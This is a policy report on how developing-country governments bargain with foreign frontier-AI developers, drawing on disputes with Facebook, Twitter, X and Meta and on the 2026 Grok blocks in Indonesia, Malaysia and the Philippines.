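# How Global South Governments Regulate Frontier AI and Bargain with Its Developers

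## What gives a government or an AI developer bargaining power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A few companies in the United States and China train these models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Almost every developing country therefore has to regulate, buy or block a product whose developer operates under another country's laws. When a government wants something from that developer, such as a safeguard, an office that answers letters, earlier access or a lower price, passing a law often only starts a negotiation. The outcome depends heavily on what each side would lose without a deal.

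### Where frontier models come from

Any fixed legal definition of frontier AI becomes outdated as models improve. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. To sort countries, it uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute that counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but by outside estimates both are below that threshold. Every developer in India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria was also below it as of July 2026.

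The United States and China hold nearly all the computing power needed for training at that scale. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put their combined share at about 90 percent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which draws on 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share at roughly three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Catching up is also getting more expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times each year. Few governments can afford to keep up. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points to high public debt across much of the developing world, which leaves little room for an expensive AI industrial policy.

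Developers sell access to their models through subscriptions, through APIs that other companies' software can call, and through cloud providers. The cloud providers have the most visible local presence. Microsoft has expanded its cloud business in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing power across Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. But customers can also use a frontier model that runs entirely in a data centre abroad.

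This matters for regulation because developers determine much of what a model can do before anyone deploys it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model has users. A law can impose model-level duties on the company that builds the model, such as testing it before release. It can also impose application-level duties on whoever deploys or uses the model in a product or service, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with it.

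A state that hosts the developer can inspect its premises and stop a training run. Other states can still write model-level duties into law, but they have to enforce them through whatever the developer owns or wants in the country. Schwab and colleagues describe such states as governing models from companies they "cannot license or tax". This slightly overstates the problem, since a country can license a service and tax local sales, but it is true of the training itself. Application-level duties are far easier to enforce. A bank that uses the model, for example, has a local address and already answers to a regulator, though it cannot retrain the model.

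### Who counts as the Global South

The Global South is a loose label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Some scholars prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) applies that term to countries in the same regions that have been socially and economically marginalised, and whose communities have been treated as ethnic minorities. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses "Global Majority" for people and communities and "Global South" for states and institutions. China fits most geographic definitions of either term, but it hosts frontier developers, so it is on the sellers' side in a dispute over access.

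The remaining countries are alike mainly in that they buy the technology and have little say over its rules, but their power to change that varies greatly. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, compares internet use. More than 95 percent of people are online in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, against about 41 percent in Nigeria, 35 percent in Kenya and 32 percent in Rwanda. India has more than a billion people, a state-backed digital infrastructure on which companies build services, and membership of the G20 and BRICS. Rwanda has around 14 million people, so its online population is smaller than that of a large Indian city. Losing the Indian market would have a noticeable effect on a developer's accounts, while losing Rwanda's could go unnoticed.

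The two countries are also likely to ask for different things. According to Cai and Guan, more capable Global South states tend to prioritize industrial competitiveness and influence over standards, while less capable ones focus on infrastructure and development finance. A demand that suits one group can be of almost no use to the other.

### What each side can do to the other

Governments have more levers than the lack of a domestic developer might suggest, though several of them are weak in practice:

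- An access block is an order to internet providers to stop users in the country from reaching a service. The developer need not cooperate for it to take effect. It also takes the service away from the country's own people.
- A fine works only if the state can collect it, so the developer has to have money, staff or contracts within reach.
- A local-representative rule makes a foreign firm name a person or company in the country whom the authorities can serve with orders and hold liable. Anthony and colleagues describe the problem behind it: regional offices of multinational technology companies mostly handle sales and operations, while the people in charge of policy and responsible AI work at headquarters, often in the United States.
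- Procurement lets a government set terms by contract, such as test results or a right to switch suppliers, without waiting for a legislature. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* estimates that public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries averages 13 percent of GDP, or $5.4 trillion a year. AI is still a small part of that.
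- Data and copyright law can attach conditions to the use of local records, languages and creative works in training. Much of the data lies scattered across agencies and language communities, many of them too small to interest a developer on their own.
- Energy, land and minerals are inputs to data centres and chips. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* predicts a decisive advantage for countries that solve their energy constraints. Ore in the ground gives much less leverage, because most developing countries lack the plants to process it.

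On the other side, a developer can withdraw a service, raise or cut its price, or exclude a country from the release of a new model. It can also choose a restricted release, which makes a model available only to selected organisations, usually for security reasons. Another source of bargaining power is investment. Anthony and colleagues observe that governments worry that protecting the public from a technology company will drive away much-needed money, and that many see a research hub from Google or Microsoft as a source of economic growth. A minister with that worry may soften a rule before the company makes any threat or request.

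The developer's home government can also help, chiefly through trade pressure. But it is an unreliable ally for a company selling abroad, as Anthropic found in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) reported the company's public objection that the directive had not specified the security concern. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and international users got Fable back the next day.

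For most of those weeks Anthropic could not have delivered the models to a foreign government, whatever that government offered to pay. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that an administrative order can end access to a frontier model without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. They compare the case with satellite navigation, where European allies built Galileo because Washington might deny them the GPS signal. An American developer's promise of access is therefore worth somewhat less than it appears, though nobody outside the US government can say how much less.

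### How outside options set the terms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties divide what they gain by cooperating. Each party has an outside option, the best result it can get if the talks fail. The joint gain is the deal's total value to both parties minus the total value of their outside options. Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the terms that maximise the product of their individual gains over their outside options. If they can transfer value to each other without loss, each gets the value of its outside option plus half the joint gain.

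In an invented case, a developer stands to earn $30 million in profit from a country. Its model is worth $100 million to the country, and the next-best model is worth $80 million. If the talks fail, the developer earns nothing there and the country uses the next-best model. Before any concessions, a deal is worth $30 million to the developer and an extra $20 million to the country. The joint gain is $50 million, so each side should come out $25 million ahead. The country must therefore end up with $105 million. The model provides $100 million of that, and the developer provides the other $5 million by complying with rules it would have preferred to ignore.

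Now change only the quality of the alternative:

| Next-best model is worth | Joint gain | Country ends with | Developer ends with | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $35 million | $112.5 million | $17.5 million | Developer, $12.5 million |
| $80 million | $50 million | $105 million | $25 million | Developer, $5 million |
| $20 million | $110 million | $75 million | $55 million | Country, $25 million |

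In the last row, the developer keeps its whole profit and gains another $25 million. That gain could come as a payment from the treasury, a higher price, a tax break or a rule that the government quietly drops.

In the table, the developer's concession equals half the amount by which its profit in the country exceeds what the country would lose by switching. A government therefore wins concessions only when a breakdown in talks would hurt the developer more than the country. The country's size alone does not determine which side would be hurt more. If every figure in the middle row doubled, the concession would double to $10 million but remain the same share of the market.

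Bargaining power thus depends largely on the gap between the best model and the alternative. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones the "frontier premium". It may be small for everyday purposes. Zenobia Chan's opinion piece in The Straits Times, *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), ranks price and continuous availability above having the smartest model. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) similarly finds that African developers choose based on affordability, access and agency. A buyer with those priorities has a decent alternative, often a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

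For cyber defence the premium looks much larger. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test in July 2026 of Kimi K3, then a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. A country could therefore be in the top row of the table when it buys a tutor for schools and near the bottom row when it wants help protecting its power grid. The country's own capacity matters too. Cai and Guan note that running a downloaded model still takes specialised chips and a technical team, so a free model is a poorer fallback for Rwanda than for India.

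Some levers, such as an enforceable fine, work by shifting an outside option. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the state could collect $10 million from a developer that refused to comply. Refusal would then leave the developer $10 million worse off and the country $10 million better off, and the concession in the middle row would rise from $5 million to $15 million. If the developer had neither local assets nor a local representative, the state probably couldn't collect the fine, and the concession would fall back to $5 million. An access block doesn't shift an outside option, because it only puts the failure of the talks into effect and leaves the country with its $80 million alternative.

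These calculations assume that each dollar the developer spends on compliance is worth a dollar to the country, which often will not be true. If each dollar brought the country two dollars of benefit, the developer's spending in the middle row would rise to $10 million. If it brought less than about 67 cents, the developer would spend nothing on compliance under Nash's rule. On this reasoning, a government does better to ask for things that cost the developer little and benefit the country a lot, such as a filter for one kind of image, than for long reports that ministry staff don't have time to read.

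### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats one country in isolation, but a developer also has to consider the next government that will ask for the same concession. If each dollar conceded here costs the developer another 50 cents elsewhere, that alone would reduce the $5 million concession to zero.

Accounts differ on how far a developer's concession to one government spreads to other countries. One argument that Schwab and colleagues review is that companies can easily vary AI compliance by market, because the trained model stays the same everywhere and only the documentation changes. A company can therefore give European customers full documentation and everyone else much less. A rival argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market costs too much, so the European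 standard becomes the global one for companies that sign the code. Both may be right about different demands. Changes to the model are harder to confine to one market than documentation is, which gives a developer a reason to refuse them to a small country. But it also means that a small country may get such a change without having to bargain for it, once a large market has insisted.

Market size matters more than the table suggests because some compliance costs are fixed. A local representative, lawyers and an annual audit might cost $2 million (another invented figure) in either India or Rwanda. A government can require them if the developer makes $50 million in profit in its country, but a developer making $1 million would rather leave, so the government would have to waive the rule or lose the service. It could in principle pay the difference, but it would be odd for a state to subsidise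 a foreign company's compliance with its law.

Groups within a country also have different interests in the bargain. The $100 million in the example goes to students, programmers and firms, while the benefits of compliance may go to other people or to the state. Voters who like the service will blame the minister who blocked it, even if the next-best model is nearly as good, and a developer that knows this can wait for the government to give way. If the service has just caused a public scandal, however, blocking it may win the minister votes.

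Finally, the developer's home government can make threats during the negotiation. If the US government would answer a block with tariffs that cost the country $10 million, the country's outside option in the middle row falls from $80 million to $70 million, and the developer no longer needs to make a concession. The threat only has to be believable, so the tariff may never take effect. Such a threat can also come from a dispute that has little to do with AI, which makes it hard for the country's negotiators to predict the consequences of a demand.

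## What governments learned from disputes with social media companies

Governments in the Global South used most of these levers on social media companies before they tried them on AI developers. Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp were also foreign services that large populations came to rely on, and their staff wrote the rules in California. Officials can learn something about this kind of bargaining from four disputes since 2017.

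### Facebook in Myanmar, 2017–2018

By 2018 about 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to an estimate in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Facebook had few rivals there. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes "Social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media" from remarks to reporters that March by Marzuki Darusman, the chair of a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar.

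After attacks by a Rohingya armed group on 25 August 2017, Myanmar's army carried out "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, an ethnic minority. Euronews (2018) reported that a UN mission had gathered hundreds of accounts of gang rape, killings of children and the burning of villages. For *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of such crimes, examined posts made on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017 to trace the military's part in spreading hatred. Facebook did not remove the pages until August 2018, a year after the violence began.

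Neither the UN investigators nor Myanmar's government bargained with Facebook in the usual sense. The investigators wanted Facebook to act, but they could only publish findings. The government could have given orders, but the investigators concluded that its civilian leaders had allowed hate speech to thrive, and the army was itself a source of it. In August 2018 the investigators described Facebook as a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). Facebook removed the pages that month and commissioned an outside assessment. When it published the assessment in November, Facebook (2018) accepted that it had not done enough before that year to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The episode ended there, without a fine or a settlement.

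Myanmar's experience strongly supports acting before a service becomes most people's main source of news, because Facebook's corrections came too late for the people they might have protected. It offers much less support for requiring companies to have local representatives, since a Facebook office in the capital would have answered to the same authorities that tolerated or spread the hatred.

### Nigeria's suspension of Twitter, 2021–2022

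Nigeria's dispute with Twitter began when the company deleted posts in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened to treat separatists "in the language they understand", as TheCable's *Pay tax, support government to manage prohibited content* recounts. Shortly afterwards, on 4 or 5 June 2021 (reports differ), the government blocked the service nationwide. The official reason, quoted by DW, was persistent use of the platform for activities "capable of undermining Nigeria's corporate existence", but critics saw the block as retaliation for the deletions.

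The block lasted until 13 January 2022, a little over seven months. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, who led the talks for Nigeria as head of its information technology agency, then announced that Twitter had agreed to every condition. VICE lists three: Twitter had to designate a country representative, establish a legal entity in Nigeria by the end of March 2022, and comply with its tax obligations. The government also said Twitter would follow Nigerian law on prohibited content.

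It is unclear how much Twitter conceded. Global Voices' *Twitter's deal with Nigerian government sacrifices digital rights* (2022) reports that Twitter neither confirmed nor denied the deal, and allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) reports that the text was still secret in 2026. The public therefore has only the government's list of Twitter's promises and cannot check it against the agreement. The dispute does show that Twitter could go without its Nigerian users for seven months.

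### Brazil's block of X, 2024

Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, refused a Brazilian Supreme Court order to remove certain accounts. On 17 August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, dismissed the staff and withdrew its legal representative (A Gazeta do Acre, 2024). Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered access to X blocked on 30 August, citing the missing representative, and a panel of five justices unanimously upheld the order three days later, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines*.

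Brazil's requirement that foreign companies have a representative came from ordinary company law. A court text published by CartaCapital (2024) relies on the 2002 Civil Code, which requires a foreign company to get government authorisation to operate in Brazil and to prove that it has appointed a representative with the power to accept the conditions of that authorisation.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. On 11 September he ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from them to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X owed another R$10 million for letting users back in for two days during the block, and R$300,000 for having no representative. On 1 October it told the court that it would pay the full R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million), according to *X informs Supreme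 Court of commitment to pay BRL 28.6M in fines* (Richter, 2024). X also removed the user accounts in dispute and reappointed the lawyer Raquel Villa Nova as its representative. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after about 40 days.

Losing the Brazilian market probably mattered more to X than the fines. Brazil seized R$18.35 million in mid-September without X's consent, and X held out for roughly two more weeks, though refusing could not bring that money back. By paying the rest, removing the accounts and naming a representative, X regained some 22 million Brazilian users, the number given at a Senate hearing that month. The seizure's main effect was to show that closing an office would not put X's money out of reach.

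Nigeria's block lasted more than five times as long as Brazil's. This may be partly because Brazil was a more valuable market for the company. Brazil's terms were also narrower and already in writing, so X knew which accounts the court wanted removed and how much it owed.

### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp $220 million on 19 July 2024, after a 38-month investigation with the country's data regulator. The FCCPC said the companies had denied Nigerians control over their data, shared it without authorisation, treated them worse than users elsewhere and abused a dominant position to force privacy policies on them. It also wanted the companies to change how they handled data.

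Meta appealed. On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld the fine and nearly all of the findings, added $35,000 in costs and set aside one order that lacked a sufficient legal basis. The tribunal also confirmed, as the FCCPC (2025) emphasised, that a consumer regulator can act on privacy even in an industry with its own regulator. Nigeria had applied a general consumer law from 2018 to a foreign platform.

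Meta then wrote in court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement, Dawn and other outlets reported in May 2025. Reports differ on which of Meta's Nigerian cases the papers belonged to. According to Channels TV (2025), the FCCPC called the talk of leaving a "calculated move" to turn the public against the regulator, and pointed out that Texas and the European Union had each fined Meta more than a billion dollars.

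More than 51 million Nigerians used Facebook, according to African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025), so the $220 million fine that Meta threatened to leave over came to a little over $4 per user. Leaving would have saved Meta money only if it expected to make less than that per user over all the years it would otherwise have stayed, or if it thought the accompanying orders would cost far more than the fine. Meta might also have worried that other African regulators would copy Nigeria. Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* found that Meta's services were still running two months after the payment deadline, and that neither side would say whether it had paid. In September 2026, more than two years after the order, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement despite Nigeria's legal victory, according to Africa Intelligence's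 *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

A parallel case had already ended badly for the state. In February 2025 the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and to change how it handled the data of more than 60 million people. Meta went to court, objecting in particular to the demand that it get approval before sending data abroad, which it called "unrealistic", as ICIR reported. A judge refused to suspend the orders while the case ran, which should have strengthened the commission's hand. But on the day the court was due to rule, the two sides announced that they would settle. The newspaper Premium Times later obtained the agreement of 30 October 2025, and allAfrica carries its comparison of the two texts:

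| Subject | NDPC's orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $32.8 million | No fine; Meta pays the commission's lawyers |
| Behavioural advertising | Get express and specific consent from users | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Meet the law's requirements for safeguards |
| Data on people who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | No specific term |
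| Videos on the dangers of data misuse | Link to them with an icon | No such term |

Meta admitted no wrongdoing and promised its "best endeavours" to improve. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that Nigerian law already required most of what Meta had promised. Ndatse also saw no clear change in how Meta treats Nigerians' data, and attributed their existing privacy controls to a global system shaped by stricter rules in places such as Europe. This fits the idea that a smaller market can get a change without pressing for it once a larger one has insisted on it.

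The commission defended the deal, saying it corrected behaviour without driving away business. The commission kept its powers over future breaches and got Meta's support for a two-year training and public awareness programme, which began in June 2026.

Private claimants have since won back some of what the commission gave up. On 25 September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled for six applicants that accepting Meta's terms of service does not mean agreeing to profiling for advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, reports that the judge ordered Meta to stop processing the applicants' data unlawfully and to file proof within eight weeks that its Nigerian operations comply with the law. The applicants had asked for $200 million and got $100,000. Meta can appeal, so the ruling does not yet settle the matter for other Nigerians.

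### Which lessons reached AI policy

In public, officials mostly drew lessons about platforms. Moraes allowed X back on condition of "absolute respect" for court decisions and national sovereignty, according to OnCuba News, which quotes him in Spanish. Abdullahi's list for Twitter included a country representative as well as tax and content rules. The FCCPC told Meta that a threat to leave would not change its decision. All three wanted foreign companies to treat local law as binding, and Brazil and Nigeria both wanted someone in the country who could be held accountable for the company.

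There is little direct evidence that these disputes shaped AI policy. One documented link is the programme that followed Nigeria's data settlement with Meta. According to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026), the programme is expected to support research and policy development on artificial intelligence, among other subjects. Meta, which trains AI models, is thus helping to pay for a regulator's work on AI. Other links come from laws that cover both social media and AI companies. Brazil's data regulator used its existing powers to order Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and Indonesia's registration rules for online services extend to chatbots.

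Similar wording is much weaker evidence of influence. Several AI laws and bills require foreign developers to name a local representative, but legislators could have copied this from Brazil's 2002 requirement, which predates Facebook, from the EU's AI Act, or from a banking statute, rather than drawing on the disputes with X or Twitter. Showing influence would require a speech or an explanatory note in which the drafters cite the platform disputes.

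The disputes also give some evidence of how well each rule works. A local office, for instance, is less useful than it sounds. Nigeria's advertising regulator issued a ₦60 billion penalty notice against Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited, but a federal court struck it down on 18 June 2026. The judge found that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. A presidential aide who defended the ruling said the regulator had also failed to prove, with admissible evidence, how Facebook Nigeria was legally related to Meta. In allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026), the commentator Ewa Izuchukwu objects that such a standard of proof will make it hard for anyone to pursue a multinational in court. A legislature can avoid the problem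 by making the named representative legally answerable for the parent company. Lawsuits by content moderators in Kenya raise a similar question about firms that work through contractors.

Myanmar shows how badly voluntary moderation can fail when a company has little reason to pay attention. After a 17-month investigation, Nigeria's data commission nevertheless moved from binding orders back to promises. Tracy Keshi of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development told Premium Times that large companies could learn from the deal that they can negotiate their way around penalties. Keshi also credited the commission with getting a major platform to make commitments at all.

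### What blocking costs

Blocking a platform first affects users who have done nothing wrong. During Nigeria's suspension of Twitter, the country's attorney general told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2021) that prosecuting users would "serve as a deterrence to others". The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that includes Nigeria, responded that month with an interim order against punishing media outlets or citizens for using the platform.

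The ECOWAS Court gave its final judgment on 14 July 2022, six months after the block had ended. It held that Nigeria had violated the freedom of expression of the plaintiffs, five Nigerian organisations and four journalists. Nigeria must bring its legal framework into line with human rights standards and must not block the platform again, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court finds Nigeria violated freedom of expression with Twitter blocking*. The judgment is binding, but a campaign group, Media Rights Agenda, still had to call publicly on the government to carry it out, according to Development Diaries' *MRA Demands Execution of ECOWAS Ruling*. The ruling came too late for the people who had lost access, and this will often happen because a court may need a year to judge a block that a ministry can impose in a day.

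Businesses also lose, but the size of the loss is hard to estimate because any figure depends on assumptions about how many sellers moved to another service or got around the block. Businesses' exposure has probably grown since 2021. The share of Nigerian internet users who use social media for work rose from 39.1 percent in 2024 to 65.2 percent in 2025, according to African Business. In Brazil, three senators called a hearing within two weeks of the block to discuss its economic effects, including the effects of freezing the accounts of Starlink, which had not been part of the original dispute.

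Despite these costs, some blocks are easier to defend than others. Nigeria's executive blocked a platform that had just deleted the president's posts, and a court later found the block unlawful. Brazil's block also cut off users who had no part in the dispute, but it enforced court orders that X had openly defied, other justices reviewed it within days, and X could end it by meeting known conditions.

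A fine leaves users' access to a service intact, at least until the company threatens to leave. When Meta threatened to leave Nigeria, digital rights groups sided with the regulator. In *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), ARTICLE 19 and several African organisations wrote that withdrawing the services would itself be an attack on freedom of expression, and they urged the Nigerian authorities to stand firm. Fines can take much longer to work than blocking a service. Brazil got what it wanted within 40 days of blocking X, while Nigeria was still negotiating with Meta more than five years after its investigation began.

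### Why AI developers are harder to pressure

When platforms gave in, they did so because they wanted to stay in the country. A social network earns money by showing advertisements to local people, and it becomes more useful to everyone as more of them join. Meta, for example, would have lost tens of millions of users by leaving Nigeria.

An AI developer may lose much less than a social media company if a government blocks its product. Its income comes largely from subscriptions and business customers, and few people in a poor country can pay $20 a month. Each answer also uses computing time, so users who pay nothing can cost the developer money, and a block might even save it a little. The threat of a block would be stronger in India or Brazil, or if developers came to rely on advertising, as Meta does.

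A block is even weaker when the developer also sells its model through cloud providers. An order blocking a chatbot's website does not stop a Lagos bank from using the same model through software hosted by an American cloud company. The government could make demands of the cloud company, but that company can only stop selling the model or filter its output. Making the developer pay for a reseller's conduct would also be difficult. If a Nigerian regulator struggled to tie Facebook Nigeria to Meta, tying an independent cloud provider to OpenAI would be even harder.

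Regulators can also see less of what chatbots produce than of what people post on social media. UN investigators could collect posts from 43 military-linked pages because the pages were public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a regulator usually depends on users' complaints, its own tests or the developer's records. Changes to a model are also harder to limit to one country, whereas X can remove an account in Brazil without affecting the rest of its service.

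Governments often have better alternatives when they bargain with AI developers than they had with Facebook, because people can switch chatbots one at a time. A new chatbot works about as well from the first day whether or not their friends use it, whereas someone who leaves WhatsApp loses touch with everyone who stays, which makes it hard for a whole country to switch. This advantage may last only until schools and ministries have built their own systems around a single model.

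AI developers differ less from social media companies when they also own a platform. Meta trains its own models and puts them in WhatsApp, and X carries Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. A government in a dispute with either company can still threaten to cut it off from a large local audience, and may already have a record of who the company's lawyer is.

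## Southeast Asia blocks Grok

Musk's company xAI launched Grok, the chatbot built into X, in 2023 and added an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content in 2025 (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). By early January 2026, people were using simple text prompts to turn pictures of women and children into sexual images. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told reporters that Grok let users edit images of real people and easily spread them on X (Michigan Public, 2026). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok that month, and by 1 February all three had agreed to let it back.

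### From the first notice to the blocks

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates the internet and broadcasting, sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January, relying mainly on the tools that let users report content. The MCMC objected that the replies did not address "the inherent risks that arise from the design and operation" of Grok, as the state news agency Bernama reported. Users can report an image only after Grok has made it and someone has seen it, and by then other people may have copied it.

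On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it tried to fix the safeguards, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualised images* (2026). Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it "insulting" to keep the service open to anyone who paid.

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, called sexual deepfakes made without consent "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens". Alexander Sabar, who heads online supervision at the ministry, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop users making pornography from real photos of Indonesian residents.

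Malaysia followed on 11 January. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, later told Parliament that the MCMC had directed internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. On 13 January Fahmi told reporters that X's answers had been pro forma and that legal action was possible. He also stressed that the order covered only Grok, not the rest of X, Bernama (2026) reported. Malaysians could still use X for other things, which probably made the block easier to defend at home.

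The Philippines announced its own block on 15 January, according to *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) dates the start of the block to 16 January. xAI said little publicly during these days. Its press address sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" when the Associated Press asked for comment.

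### How existing laws covered a chatbot

All three governments acted without waiting for an AI law. The MCMC cited Section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which bans sending obscene or grossly offensive material over a network. Trajano writes that Philippine officials treated the "undressing" of people in photos as a cybercrime and grouped it with the online sexual abuse of children. In their technical assessment, the officials also noted that Indonesia and Malaysia had already acted against Grok, so the earlier blocks helped to justify the Philippine one.

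Indonesia blocked Grok under Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. The regulation covers "private electronic system operators", which include social networks, online shops and chatbots. These companies must register with the government. According to CIPS, an Indonesian policy institute, they must also block content when the ministry orders it or face administrative sanctions.

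The ministry can therefore act against a foreign service in two situations. If the service has not registered, the ministry can have internet providers block it for that reason alone, as it did to eight platforms in 2022. If a registered service carries prohibited material, the ministry can order the company to remove it and block the service if the company doesn't comply. The ministry can take either step even if the company has no office or bank account in Indonesia. It also doesn't need a court order to block a service, whereas Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, does.

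Indonesia built this system in stages for websites and social media. A timeline from Open Net Korea (2023) starts with a 2010 database of sites to filter, followed by a 2014 regulation on "negative content" and a 2016 amendment to the electronic information law that greatly widened the government's powers. A government regulation on electronic systems came in 2019, and the registration rules a year later. These rules don't distinguish between images made by people and images made by models, so officials could apply them to Grok without having to define a chatbot.

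Trajano thinks the three governments' experience with blocking online services explains the Grok blocks better than religious conservatism does. They had already blocked services over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and knew how to do it. Other religious societies faced the same images but did not act as aggressively.

### What X promised, and who was to check it

The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia, conditionally, on 1 February. (ContentAsia reported on 26 January that Indonesia had already restored access, but the ministry's own statement of 1 February describes the restoration as still in progress.)

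| | Philippines | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of block | 5 or 6 days | 12 days | 22 days |
| What X offered | An explanation and "corrective actions" | Additional preventive and safety measures; compliance with Malaysian law | A written commitment with "concrete steps" against misuse |
| Who was to check | The cybercrime centre, which said it had done so | The MCMC, by continued monitoring | The ministry, by continuous verification |
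| Stated consequence of a breach | None reported | Firm action under Malaysian law | Corrective action, including another suspension |

Malaysia's terms came out of a meeting on 21 January between X, the MCMC and the communications ministry. X repeated its commitment to complying with Malaysian law at the meeting, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Access to Grok on X restored* (2026). The MCMC then announced that X had put the additional measures in place, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) notes that the MCMC did not say what they were. The MCMC had also appointed solicitors to begin "legal proceedings" against X and xAI. It did not explain what the proceedings would involve, and it is unclear what became of them.

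X Corp gave Indonesia the most formal promise, a written one. Sabar called it "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". Sabar also described the measures already in place as "layered", a term that does not specify whether xAI had retrained the model, filtered prompts, blocked finished images or done all three. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the ministry reserved the right to suspend Grok again. According to RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026), the ministry did not regard the decision to restore access as an unconditional easing.

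Philippine officials came closest to saying they had tested Grok's safeguards. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Renato Paraiso, deputy head of the country's cybercrime centre. The officials did not say in that announcement which prompts they had tried or how often Grok refused them.

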